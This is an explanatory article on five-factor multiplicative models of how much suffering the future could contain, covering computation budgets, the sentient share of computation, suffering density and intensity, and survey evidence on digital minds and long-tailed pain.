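# Multiplicative factor models of how much suffering the future could contain

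## What a factor model of future suffering is

A factor model of future suffering estimates how much suffering the future could contain by multiplying several quantities, each with its own uncertainty. These are typically the physical resources a future civilization commands, the share of those resources that goes into minds that can feel, how much of what those minds feel is suffering, how bad that suffering is, and how long these conditions last. The models belong to a small literature on s-risks, or suffering risks, a term that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reserves for events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. Writers in this literature want to know which kinds of future deserve the most effort, which requires at least a rough idea of how much suffering different futures would hold.

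A *scenario* is one complete way the future could go. It contains a definite amount of suffering, whether or not anybody could ever measure it. Baumann, in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, writes this amount as S(ω), where ω stands for the scenario. *Expected suffering*, also called the mean, is the average of S(ω) over all scenarios, weighted by their probabilities P:

E(S) = ∫ S(ω) dP(ω)

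The *median* is the amount that suffering is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so a thousand and a million are three orders of magnitude apart.

The mean and median can differ enormously. In an invented example, ninety-nine of a hundred equally likely scenarios contain a billion years of suffering each, and the last contains ten trillion. The median is a billion years, but the mean is about 101 billion, because the worst scenario contributes 99 percent of the total. A similar effect appears in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), which tries to forecast how many AI systems will soon have traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, that make them candidates for moral concern. The plausible range covers several orders of magnitude, and the expected number depends mostly on very high counts in unlikely scenarios.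 Virtual friends and personal secretaries make up most of the population in the median case, while participants in simulations and replacements for office workers contribute most to the mean.

### The five factors

Written out in full, the model is

S = R × f × d × i × T

The equation combines several partial models, and no single author states it in exactly this form. It is useful because each factor raises a separate question that depends on separate evidence.

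| Symbol | Factor | Unit | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Computation performed | operations per year | 10^30 |
| f | Share of computation that is sentient | none (between 0 and 1) | 10^-3 |
| d | Suffering density | years of suffering per sentient operation | 3.2 × 10^-24 |
| i | Intensity | none (relative to a reference experience) | 1 |
| T | Duration | years | 10^6 |

Sentient computation is computation that gives rise to experience, if any does. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all. If they could not, f is zero for digital computation, which then adds nothing to the total, whatever the other factors are.

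Shiller gives a reason to count operations rather than minds, which is that digital individuals are hard to tell apart. One AI model on one cluster of chips might carry on conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and it is unclear whether that makes one individual or a hundred. Counting operations avoids this problem, but the modeler must then decide what a given number of operations amounts to, and d must reflect that decision. The choice also assumes that computations run by advanced civilizations will create most of the suffering of the far future, as Tomasik (2016) states explicitly in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*. The suffering of wild animals on other planets, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also includes among the s-risks, would enter the product only if the modeler treated their brains as computers and added their operations to R.

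R × f is a number of sentient operations per year. Multiplying by d gives years of suffering per calendar year, and multiplying by T gives total years of suffering. The intensity i has no unit, but with it the result is in years of suffering as bad as the reference experience. These are years of experience, which need not take a calendar year to live through. Tomasik remarks that a simulated human would probably live through a year of experience in much less than a calendar year if the hardware is fast. A thousand years of suffering per calendar year could therefore mean a thousand minds at human speed or one mind running a thousand times faster.

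A civilization would presumably run many kinds of mind, so d and i are averages, and i has to be averaged over years of suffering. If nine-tenths of those years have intensity 1 and the other tenth have intensity 100, then i is 10.9, and the more intense tenth accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total suffering.

### A worked example

Suppose a civilization performs 10^30 operations a year, devotes a thousandth of them to sentient computation, and continues this way for a million years. Suppose also that running one mind for one year takes 3.2 × 10^22 operations, that each mind spends a tenth of its time suffering, and that this suffering is exactly as bad as the reference experience. These values are assumed to illustrate the arithmetic and are not predictions.

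Only the estimate of the computation needed for a mind-year is based on a source. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, which gives 3.16 × 10^22 operations. Dividing a tenth of a year of suffering by that number makes d about 3.2 × 10^-24. Carlsmith's estimate is for performing tasks, so using it here also assumes that the same amount of computation would produce an experience.

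With these values, the civilization performs 10^27 sentient operations a year, enough for about 31,000 minds at any one time. Together these minds experience about 3,000 years of suffering each calendar year, or about 3 billion years of suffering over a million years.

Multiplying any one factor by ten raises the total to 30 billion years, whether the civilization has ten times the computers, gives ten times the share to sentient minds, runs minds that need a tenth as much computing power, makes their suffering ten times as bad, or lasts ten times as long. Cutting any factor tenfold lowers the total to 300 million. If all five estimates are ten times too low, the true total is 3 × 10^14 years, and if all five are ten times too high, it is about 30,000. Modest errors in each factor can therefore produce totals that differ by ten orders of magnitude, although independent errors will seldom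 all be in the same direction.

A modeler could be wrong about a factor by more than ten times. Carlsmith gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second for the brain's main signaling and learning processes. With the other four factors unchanged, the low end would raise the example's total to 300 billion years, and the high end would lower it to 30 million.

Multiplying duration by intensity also involves the ethical assumption that one can be freely exchanged for the other. A state that lasts ten times as long at a tenth of the intensity yields the same total. Some moral views reject this. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes versions of negative utilitarianism (roughly, the view that morality is about minimizing suffering) on which preventing certain intense forms of suffering always takes priority over other aims. Someone who holds such a view could still use a factor model, but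 would have to set an intensity threshold and count only the years of suffering above it.

Another mistake is to count the duration twice. R has to be a yearly rate, but many estimates of physical resources are totals that already include the duration, such as the number of operations a civilization could perform before its energy runs out. The correct formula for a total budget B is S = B × f × d × i. In the example, B is 10^30 × 10^6, or 10^36 operations. A modeler who uses 10^36 as R and then multiplies by T again will get 3 × 10^15 years, a million times too many. The error is visible in the units, which come out as years of suffering multiplied by calendar years.

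### Where the form comes from

The oldest part is a rule for valuing a single experience. Tomasik multiplies an agent's sentience by the intensity and duration of its emotion to get the emotion's moral value or disvalue. Sentience here means the morally relevant complexity of a mental life, and intensity is relative to what is typical for that agent. Sentience is measured in "sents". One sent-year is the amount of experience in a year of a typical human life, weighted by complexity, and a fly might have 0.01 sents. A fly that spends a year in a state ten times as intense as its ordinary emotions would then count for 0.1, while a human who spends the year at ordinary intensity would count for 1.

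Tomasik then scales the rule up to whole civilizations. Each has an average computing capacity of N sent-years, and a multiplier, confusingly called T, represents how much more it matters to influence a unit of future digital sentience than a unit of present biological sentience. T reflects both intensity and the greater control that programmers have over digital minds. Because N is a total, duration is not a separate factor and the double count cannot arise. N also combines R, f and some of d into one number. The five-factor form separates them again but has no factor for the sent. A modeler who thinks a fly's suffering matters a hundredth as much as a human's must therefore include that weight in i, and only once.

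Tomasik compared short-term help with efforts aimed at the far future, using a single value for each parameter. Tomasik acknowledges the weakness of this procedure: extreme values may dominate an expected value. The parameters were therefore deliberately set higher than seemed reasonable as medians. The 3 billion years above is similarly ambiguous, because a product of medians can differ greatly from a product of means, and a point estimate alone doesn't show which it is.

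A second ancestor deals with time. Adamczewski (2017), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, a paper whose manuscript bears the name Sittler (2018), divides the future into periods, such as centuries, and gives its expected value as

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

where P(t) is the probability that civilization reaches period t, N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings if it does, and Q(t) is the expected average value of their lives during that period. If N and Q stay constant they come out of the sum, and what remains is the sum of the survival probabilities, which is the expected number of periods that civilization lasts. At a steady extinction risk of one percent per century this is 99 centuries. The sum over P(t) therefore does the work of T, and the five-factor equation is the special case in which nothing changes from year to year. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of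 Existential Risk Mitigation*, later extended the model to more complicated patterns of risk and growth.

Adamczewski's model differs from the five-factor equation in two important ways. First, Q(t) can be negative, and V is a net value in which happiness offsets suffering, so a future with vast amounts of both could score close to zero. A model of suffering does not subtract happiness. Second, Adamczewski multiplies averages to get an average, whereas the five-factor equation describes one scenario at a time. Multiplying averages is valid only under certain assumptions, including that the number of beings and their quality of life are independent across possible worlds. Adamczewski concedes that technology may well raise both.

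The idea of treating future suffering as a probability distribution comes from Baumann, who suggests at the end of the essay that it could plausibly be the product of many independent factors. Baumann's examples, the degree of cooperation or conflict and the distribution of values, are social conditions that, unlike operations per year, have no natural unit. A modeler could express them only as multipliers on some baseline, for example by supposing that open conflict makes a future five times worse than peace. They also come earlier in the chain of causes. Conflict might raise i, and indifferent values might raise f, so a modeler who has already accounted for conflict and values in the five factors should not multiply by them again.

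### Extreme outcome dominance

Baumann is interested in the distribution because it bears on whether people who want to reduce future suffering should concentrate on the worst outcomes, or whether expected suffering is spread over a wide range of plausible futures. The *extreme outcome dominance hypothesis* is that the worst outcomes account for most expected suffering. To make this precise, Baumann ranks scenarios by how much suffering they contain, takes the worst ones up to a chosen total probability, and calculates their share of expected suffering. In one version of the hypothesis, the worst 1 percent of outcomes account for more than 50 percent of expected suffering, and in another the worst 5 percent account for more than 80 percent. Baumann admits that these thresholds are arbitrary, and also considers measures borrowed from the study of income inequality.

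The invented set of a hundred scenarios easily passes the first test, since its worst 1 percent holds 99 percent of the mean. If the same ten-trillion-year scenario instead had a probability of one in a million, it would contribute only 10 million years to a mean of about a billion, and the worst 1 percent of outcomes would hold about 2 percent of expected suffering. The worst case would be as bad as before, but probability would fall off faster as suffering grows. The shape of a distribution's upper tail describes how fast probability falls off.

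The Center on Long-Term Risk's argument for working on worst cases assumes that moving from the worst outcomes to the median future would prevent many times more suffering than moving from the median future to one with none. In both versions of the example, the first change would prevent nearly ten thousand times as much suffering as the second, but worst cases dominate the mean in only one version. The argument therefore also depends on a premise, included in the Center's guide, that the worst cases are not too improbable to matter in practice.

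Baumann argues that if the hypothesis is true, it is worth thinking about specific scenarios and how to prevent them; if it is false, strategies that do some good across many scenarios look better. But he grants that one could accept the hypothesis and still prefer broad strategies, because the worst outcomes may come about in ways nobody has thought of. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* adds that even the worst 1 percent of outcomes may vary widely. The worst scenarios may also be hard to do much about. Some may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there, in which case the effort would do more good elsewhere even if the hypothesis is true.

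## Physical resources and the share spent on sentient computation

To estimate R, the number of operations a civilization performs each year, modelers divide the energy the civilization can collect by the energy each operation uses. The energy available depends mainly on how far the civilization spreads, and the energy per operation depends on how close its computers come to the limits of physics. For most published estimates, modelers also divide by the computation one mind needs, which gives a number of minds. The five-factor equation includes that division in the suffering density d, so dividing a published number of minds by the computation per mind would count it twice.

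### From energy to operations

Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins rather than the duration. Erasing a bit takes energy because a bit that might have been 0 or 1 becomes 0, which lowers the entropy of the memory (roughly, its disorder). By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy elsewhere must rise by at least as much. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

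The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. A civilization that captured all of this light and computed exactly at the Landauer limit at room temperature could erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second, or 4 × 10^54 per year. If every operation erases one bit, R for one star is 4 × 10^54 operations per year. At the same efficiency, the 10^30 operations per year in the earlier worked example would need 91 watts. Ordinary computers erase many bits in a single arithmetic operation on long numbers, so they would perform fewer operations with the same energy.

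A differently designed computer could do more computation with the same energy, because the limit applies only to erasing information. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) describe the standard way around it in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. A reversible computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its memory is blank again. None of these steps requires a minimum amount of energy. However, physical errors still occur, and correcting them requires erasing bits, as does preparing new memory. The number of operations a civilization can perform for each bit it erases is therefore another uncertain quantity in R.

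### The computation needed for one mind

Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 operations per second comes from work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and draws on four methods of estimation and conversations with more than 30 experts. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gets a higher figure, 10^16, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second, though it expresses doubt that 100 operations a second could faithfully simulate a synapse. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 10^18 for a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces the causal workings of a brain in detail. With the low end of Carlsmith's range, 10^13, these figures span five orders of magnitude.

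Part of the disagreement is about what the computer has to do. Copying a brain synapse by synapse should take more computation than matching its performance by the most efficient method. Producing an experience might require only some of what a brain does, or it might require features that matter little for performance.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, assumes that a digital mind would need about as much power as a human brain, or 20 watts, and so avoids counting operations. This assumption is cautious, because at Landauer's limit and room temperature, 10^15 operations per second would take about 3 microwatts if each operation erased one bit. A given amount of sunlight could then support about seven million times as many minds as Newberry's figure implies. Differences in assumed efficiency account for much of the gap between published totals.

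### From one planet to everything within reach

Newberry estimates how many lives the future could hold on Earth, in the solar system, in the Milky Way, and in the "affectable universe", the region that humanity could still influence given the speed of light and the expansion of space. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, a figure Newberry takes from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

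For biological humans on Earth, Newberry assumes 11 billion lives per century, based on a United Nations projection for 2100, over a million years. For the solar system, Newberry multiplies the population by two billion, roughly the ratio of the Sun's total output to the part that reaches Earth. The expected duration becomes 2.5 billion years, halfway between a million years and the end of the Sun's main lifetime. Newberry assumes that one percent of the available light powers digital minds. For larger scales, Newberry multiplies by the number of stars and then by the number of galaxies.

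| Extent of settlement | Biological lives per century | Digital lives per century | Total biological lives | Total digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar system | 10^19 | 10^23 | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^34 | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^35 | 10^44 | 10^45 | 10^54 |

The totals already include duration, so only the columns for lives per century are relevant to R. The number of digital lives per century rises by nine orders of magnitude from Earth to the solar system, by another eleven to the galaxy, and by another ten to everything within reach.

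The biological column appears to contain an arithmetic error. Newberry says that the galaxy's figure is the solar system's multiplied by the number of stars, but 2 × 10^19 times 10^11 is 2 × 10^30, and the table gives 10^25. Correcting this would raise the biological estimates for the galaxy and the affectable universe by about five orders of magnitude. The digital figures do not have this problem. Newberry describes the report as a working draft that likely contains errors, and the table is more reliable as an illustration of scale than as a set of forecasts.

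Bostrom, whose estimates Newberry uses for comparison, calculated the largest scale differently. Bostrom supposed that probes traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^20 stars. If a tenth of these had a habitable planet, and each planet held a billion people for a billion years, there would be about 10^35 human lives. For digital minds, Bostrom assumed that a structure enclosing a star could power 10^47 operations per second. All the reachable stars could then power about 10^67 operations per second, or 10^85 operations over the 10^18 seconds that a typical star shines. An emulation running at 10^18 operations per second for a hundred years uses about 10^27 operations, so the total would be enough for 10^58 lives.

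Arbital's calculation assumes only 10^42 operations per second from each star and a stellar lifetime of a billion years. It gives 10^54 years of good life, which Arbital labels "extreme handwaving". Bostrom's 10^58 lives of a hundred years each come to 10^60 years, a million times as many, even though both calculations assume that a civilization settles everything it can reach.

According to Sandberg and colleagues, such a civilization could reach about 6 × 10^50 kilograms of matter by traveling at half the speed of light and about 2 × 10^52 at 99 percent, or 36 times as much. The kinds of matter it can use make a larger difference. Of the larger total, planets and other solid bodies make up 3 × 10^47 kilograms, less than a ten-thousandth, while dark matter makes up about 85 percent. Stars release less than a thousandth of their mass as light, so a civilization that could turn their matter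 directly into energy would have over a thousand times more energy than one that relied on starlight. All these figures assume that no other civilization has claimed the matter first.

Whether a civilization spreads that far depends partly on what it wants. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it may be to reach a near-best future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider widespread settlement of other star systems feasible and even likely if humanity survives. They also describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who might see no reason to make it bigger. Some environmentalist or suffering-focused outlooks would favor leaving most of the cosmos untouched. Even with the same technology, these futures could differ in R by twenty or thirty orders of magnitude.

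Even a small probability of the largest scale then dominates the mean. Suppose a modeler assigns a 90 percent chance that civilization stays on Earth, 9 percent that it fills the solar system, 0.9 percent that it fills the galaxy, and 0.1 percent that it fills the affectable universe. With Newberry's digital figures, the median is 10^14 lives per century and the mean is 10^41. The probability also lies in four widely separated clumps, unless the modeler allows for civilizations that fill only part of each region.

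### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization could do far more computation with the same resources by waiting for the universe to cool. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so each joule can erase more bits in colder surroundings. They assume that the civilization would send its waste heat into the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe that is now at about 3 kelvins and cools as space expands. After about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of the surroundings levels off near 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvins because the expansion is accelerating. Computation at that temperature would be about 10^30 times more efficient than at 3 kelvins. On this reasoning, the mass of the Earth used in the far future could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if it were used today. They call this strategy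 aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest it as a reason why humans see no signs of aliens.

Achieving the full gain would be extraordinarily slow. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the ordinary matter of a large cluster of galaxies could support 10^115 erasures near the lowest temperature, with a pause of about 100 quadrillion years after each one. A design they consider more realistic would run at 10^-8 kelvins, the point at which quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors, and would allow 10^93 erasures. That is about 300 million times as many as at 3 kelvins, whereas the full gain is a factor of 10^30.

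Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's limit but reject the assumption that entropy has to go into the background radiation. What a civilization uses up when it erases bits, they argue, is negentropy, the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have. Consider a hot tank of gas and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, the engine can power the erasure of bits, and the entropy removed from the computer's memory ends up in the cold tank. The process stops when both tanks reach the same temperature. The largest number of bits it can erase is

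N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two tanks at the start and S_max is their entropy at the end. The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in the formula, so a civilization gains nothing by waiting for it to fall.

The two sides disagree about how common such tanks are. Sandberg and colleagues noted that an ordered store of some other quantity could be used instead of energy to erase bits, but expected that making one would take work unless an untapped one already existed in nature. Bennett and colleagues reply that the present universe is full of systems at different temperatures, all of which can absorb entropy. Their position seems stronger, since stars and cold planets are such systems, and it removes the reason to stay idle now.

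The argument by Bennett and colleagues still allows for a gain later on. Once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to equilibrium, the only difference it can still exploit is the one between its warm matter and the cooling sky. In their simplified model, the number of additional bits it can erase is inversely proportional to the final temperature of the background, as the original argument claimed. A civilization could therefore compute freely today and still get this gain at the end. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether the gain would remain in a more realistic model of the universe. They warn that the background radiation available to a civilization may be finite, which could undermine both their own argument and the one they criticize.

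An unsettled question in thermodynamics can thus change the total budget of operations by a factor of up to 10^30, as large as the difference between Newberry's digital estimates for Earth and for the affectable universe. Giving the full gain a one-in-a-million chance multiplies the expected budget by about 10^24 but barely changes the median. The gain applies to the total budget B, not the yearly rate R, which would be tiny in a civilization that pauses for quadrillions of years between erasures.

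### What sentient computation might be for

The sentient share f, the fraction of a civilization's computation devoted to sentient minds, cannot exceed one. An estimate of a thousandth can therefore be too low by at most a factor of a thousand, but too high by any factor. To show how little his conclusions depend on digital minds, Newberry imagines a skeptical reader who expects them to receive a trillionth of future resources. Even if digital lives were a billion times as resource-efficient as biological ones, there would then be only one digital life for every thousand biological lives.

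People might want some computers to be sentient. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, collected suggestions that included companions, digital children, and uploads, which are digital continuations of particular people. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful minds without much autonomy or growth. A civilization that valued pleasant experience above everything else might build such a future, which would push f toward one. The common-sense utopia could have a very low f, even with enormous computers, if it used them for other things.

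The sentient share of computation used for economic work is harder to estimate. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents argued that economically valuable tasks do not require experience, so f could stay near zero even in an economy run entirely by software. Others expected experience to emerge as a side effect of intelligence, agency, or training in complex environments. If they are right, ordinary digital workers would be sentient even if nobody intended it, and f could be large. Respondents were divided on whether digital minds would be created deliberately. Their median estimate was that 10 percent of digital minds would be designed for social interaction with humans, although about a third expected most to have such roles.

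Simulations and entertainment raise the same problem. A program that predicts how a crowd will behave might model each person in a few lines of code or in enough detail to produce a mind. Game characters could be anything from scripts to full emulations. A large program could also contain sentient subroutines, component processes that have experiences even if the program as a whole has none. To estimate f, a modeler would need to know both how much computation goes to each purpose and how much detail an experience requires.

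One survey respondent wrote that present-day language models might already have experiences, scattered in small quantities over very many moments. Another expected systems with less welfare capacity (how much a being can be benefited or harmed) than humans to outnumber humanity quickly, and together to match its welfare capacity within a year or two. On such views, f could be high while each operation contributes very little, and d or i would have to account for that small contribution.

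### Forecasts of digital minds

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only minds that were created by a civilization from Earth and had at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human.

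The median respondent gave a 90 percent probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent probability that somebody will eventually create one. Only 8 of the 66 who answered the second question gave a probability below 50 percent. The median probability of creation was 4.5 percent by 2025, 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050, and 65 percent by 2100.

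Participants also estimated how fast the population might grow, assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that digital minds would take one year to reach the collective welfare capacity of a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion, and ten for a trillion. The averages were much longer, about 89 years for a billion and 498 for a trillion, even excluding participants who answered "never". A few expected growth to take centuries or millennia.

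Hardware might not prevent such growth. One argument in the responses was that a trillion minds at 10^15 operations per second each would need 10^27 operations per second, which might be available when the first digital mind appears. At 20 watts each, the minds would consume 20 terawatts, about a hundredth of the power that Newberry allots to digital minds on Earth. A participant also pointed out that assuming the first digital mind arrives by 2040 favors fast growth, because it selects futures in which digital minds are easy to make.

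These numbers are weak evidence about f. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups and warn that people who consider the subject plausible or important are probably overrepresented. Answers also varied by profession, with the median probability of digital minds by 2040 at about 50 percent among both digital-minds researchers and AI specialists, 35 percent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among forecasters, who numbered only seven. A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), which Caviola and Saad recommend as more representative of AI researchers, also found a median date of 2050 for a 50 percent chance of AI systems with subjective experience. This agreement makes it less likely that the date is a product of recruitment, but neither group of respondents can check its opinions against a known case of machine experience.

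### Why the share may be zero

The main argument that digital minds are possible is that what matters about a brain is how it functions, not what it is made of. Several respondents supported this with a thought experiment. If engineers replaced a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that did the same job, the person would go on thinking and talking as before, and it seems implausible that their experience would fade unnoticed. Skeptics answered that experience may require a biological substrate, or that no computation is enough to produce it. A few respondents thought the question might be badly formed, with no fact of the matter.

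If the skeptics are right, f is zero for digital computation in every possible future. Even if they are wrong, f could be zero in some futures because a society bans digital minds, decides not to take on obligations to them, or develops advanced AI in a way that never produces experience.

The chance that f is zero has to enter the model separately. Let p be the probability that f is above zero. Then

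E(S) = p × E(S | f > 0)

where the last term is expected suffering on the assumption that some computation is sentient. With p at 73 percent, the possibility of zero lowers the mean by only 27 percent. A skeptic who put p at one percent would lower it a hundredfold, still a small change beside the differences in R. The median reacts differently. If p is below one half, the median amount of suffering from digital minds is exactly zero, however bad the other scenarios are. If p is 73 percent, the overall median lies at about the 32nd percentile of the scenarios in which f is above zero. A bell curve over the logarithm of f cannot represent any of this, since zero has no logarithm.

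Using the survey's 73 percent as p would involve two errors, and correcting either would raise p. First, when respondents explained their dates for the first digital mind, they most often mentioned an earlier catastrophe, such as human extinction, as a barrier. If R or T already allows for extinction, it would be counted twice. Second, the survey excluded minds with much less welfare capacity than a human's, so f could be above zero even in a future with no digital minds by Caviola and Saad's definition.

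## How much of that experience is suffering, and how intense it is

Two civilizations with equal amounts of sentient computation can produce the same total of suffering in different ways. Suppose each runs a million minds, and the reference experience is a bad toothache. In the first civilization, every mind spends the year in a discomfort a tenth as bad as the toothache. In the second, ten minds spend the year in a state ten thousand times as bad as the toothache, and the others do not suffer at all. Each civilization produces 100,000 toothache-years of suffering per year, but the first has a suffering density d 100,000 times higher than the second and an intensity i 100,000 times lower.

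The difference matters on moral views that count only suffering above a certain intensity. If that threshold is the intensity of the toothache, the first total falls to zero and the second stays the same.

Estimates of d and i have to use the same definition of suffering. Suppose a mind spends 90 percent of its time in discomfort at intensity 0.01 and 1 percent at intensity 1. If both states count as suffering, the mind suffers 91 percent of the time at an average intensity of 0.021, and the product is 0.019. If only the worse state counts, it suffers 1 percent of the time at intensity 1, and the product is 0.01. A modeler who multiplies the 91 percent by an intensity of 1 gets 0.91, which is 48 times too high on the first definition and 91 times too high on the second.

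### Counting intensity twice

Some units of suffering already include intensity. A 2018 *Lancet* paper on global access to morphine proposed the suffering-intensity-adjusted life year, in which a year of worse suffering counts for more. If ten minds suffer for a year at intensity 100, they produce ten years of suffering but 1,000 intensity-adjusted years. A modeler who multiplies the 1,000 by i counts intensity twice and gets 100,000, which is a hundred times too many. The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), which campaigns for better treatment of severe pain, counts years of severe suffering, rated 7 or more out of 10, and days of extreme suffering, rated 9 or more. These units are durations, so the modeler still has to supply an intensity.

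A modeler can make a similar mistake by counting the sentient share f twice. Tomasik distinguishes the intensity of emotions per sent-year from their intensity per petaflop-year, which is the work a computer does in a year at 10^15 operations per second. Much of an advanced civilization's computation might contain little sentience, so the second figure could be far lower. Suppose one operation in a hundred is sentient, a petaflop-year of sentient computation yields one sent-year, and the average intensity per sent-year is 1,000. The intensity per petaflop-year is then 10. That figure already includes f, so multiplying it by f again would count the sentient share twice.

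### What could fix the density

Nobody has identified a digital mind yet, so we have no measurement of d for digital minds. A modeler can still ask why a civilization would run them.

An accurate simulation of a historical period would have to include the suffering of that period, so its density of suffering would be close to the original's. A detailed simulation of nature might be worse. Tomasik points out that most of the neurons on Earth-like planets would belong to invertebrates, which have short lives and potentially painful deaths. The happiness machines that Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine would have a density near zero.

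Purpose also affects intensity. Tomasik expects simulations run for scientific accuracy to contain mostly ordinary emotions, whereas people who valued intense experience for its own sake might create much stronger ones. Low-level subroutines might have only faint experiences. But if 0.01 percent of future experience were 10^8 times as intense as the average experience on Earth, that alone would raise the average over all future experience to at least 10^4 times Earth's. Tomasik uses this calculation to justify a multiplier of 10^4, which covers good experiences as well as bad ones. A model of suffering would need the corresponding figure for bad experiences alone.

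How a civilization treats its minds can change d without changing the amount of computation. Tomasik gives the example that if the present world is a simulation, slaughtering farm animals more humanely prevents suffering in every copy of it but hardly changes the computation needed to run it. Programmers could design digital minds that don't suffer. If they were instead indifferent and never checked for suffering, d and i might both be high.

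A civilization might also need some suffering for practical reasons. Pain teaches animals to avoid injury, and digital minds might learn from a similar signal, though nobody knows whether it would have to feel bad or merely less good. Even if it had to feel bad, it might not have to feel very bad. Cluster headaches cause some of the worst pain that people report, and the Qualia Research Institute, an organization that studies consciousness, argues that they would suppress behavior just as much if they were ten or even a hundred times less painful. If this is right, the usefulness of pain is a reason to expect some suffering but not extreme suffering.

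### Whether felt intensity has a long tail

The Qualia Research Institute also argues that pain and pleasure are long-tailed, meaning that a few experiences are many times more intense than the rest. Part of its evidence comes from pain scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who had been stung by more than 80 species of insect, rated stings from 1 to 4 and described each step as about ten times as painful as the one before. A sting rated 4 would then hurt about 1,000 times as much as a sting rated 1. People with cluster headaches use the Kip scale, which runs from 0 to 10, and a patient group describes a 10 as ten times as intense as a 5. If every step on the Kip scale multiplies the pain by the same amount, a 10 is only about 63 times as bad as a 1.

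The institute then surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It received 110 responses and discarded 13 that might have come from bots. The remaining 97 participants described their three best and three worst experiences, rated them, and estimated how many times better or worse each was than the next. A quarter judged their worst experience at least four times as bad as their second worst, and some gave ratios above ten.

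To interpret these ratios, the institute simulated 100 people with 17,000 days of pain each, or about 45 years. In one simulation the logarithm of each day's pain followed a bell curve, and the ratios between the worst and second-worst days resembled those in the survey. In another, the pain itself followed a bell curve, and the highest ratio was around 1.3.

The first simulation fits the survey only by assuming that pain varies enormously. The logarithm of pain follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, which is about 2.2 orders of magnitude if the logarithm is natural. The worst of 17,000 days would then typically be several hundred million times as bad as the median day. The survey did not ask anyone to compare their worst day with an ordinary one. Rare disasters, such as a serious accident or the death of a parent, might also produce large ratios between the two worst experiences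 without such a wide range overall.

The survey questions also did not specify whether an experience lasted a minute or a month, so a participant who called one experience ten times as bad as another might have been thinking partly of how long it lasted. Using that ratio for i would then count some of the duration twice. Participants may also have used "ten times" loosely to mean "much worse".

One critic argued that the institute had combined two separate claims. The first is that the worst experiences are much worse than most people imagine. The second is that people rate their feelings on a logarithmic scale, so that each additional point multiplies the intensity. The first could be true even if the second is false. Schmidt's scale is logarithmic because Schmidt designed it that way, and most people probably use ratings linearly, since that is the more helpful way to tell someone how they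 feel. Nobody can put pains on a logarithmic scale unless they can already judge how many times worse one is than another.

The institute replied that people notice proportional changes in pain, such as a 10 percent increase, more readily than fixed ones, so each step up in their ratings represents a proportional increase in pain. This extends Weber's law, which states that the smallest change a person can detect in a stimulus is a fixed proportion of it. But the law relates perception to a physical quantity such as weight or brightness, so it does not by itself answer the critic's question of how ratings relate to feelings.

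### Intense suffering and common suffering

Even if the worst pains are extremely intense, they may be too rare to make up most suffering. Another critic estimated having about 8,000 seconds of mild discomfort a day and perhaps one hour of extreme pain in a lifetime. Over 80 years, that is about 65,000 hours of discomfort, so the hour of extreme pain would have to be about 65,000 times as intense to contribute as much to the total. The same critic doubted that extreme pain makes up most of animals' suffering, because they spend most of their effort on everyday needs, such as relieving mild hunger.

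In response, the institute cited a survey of people with cluster headaches. The median respondent had 70 attacks a year, compared with 730 at the 90th percentile and 2,190 at the 98th. The top 5 percent of respondents had 57 percent of all attacks. The critic accepted that cluster headaches are very unevenly distributed, but asked for other examples. These figures measure how often attacks happen rather than how much each one hurts, so they are evidence about d and not about i. People who answered the survey may also have had more attacks than those who did not.

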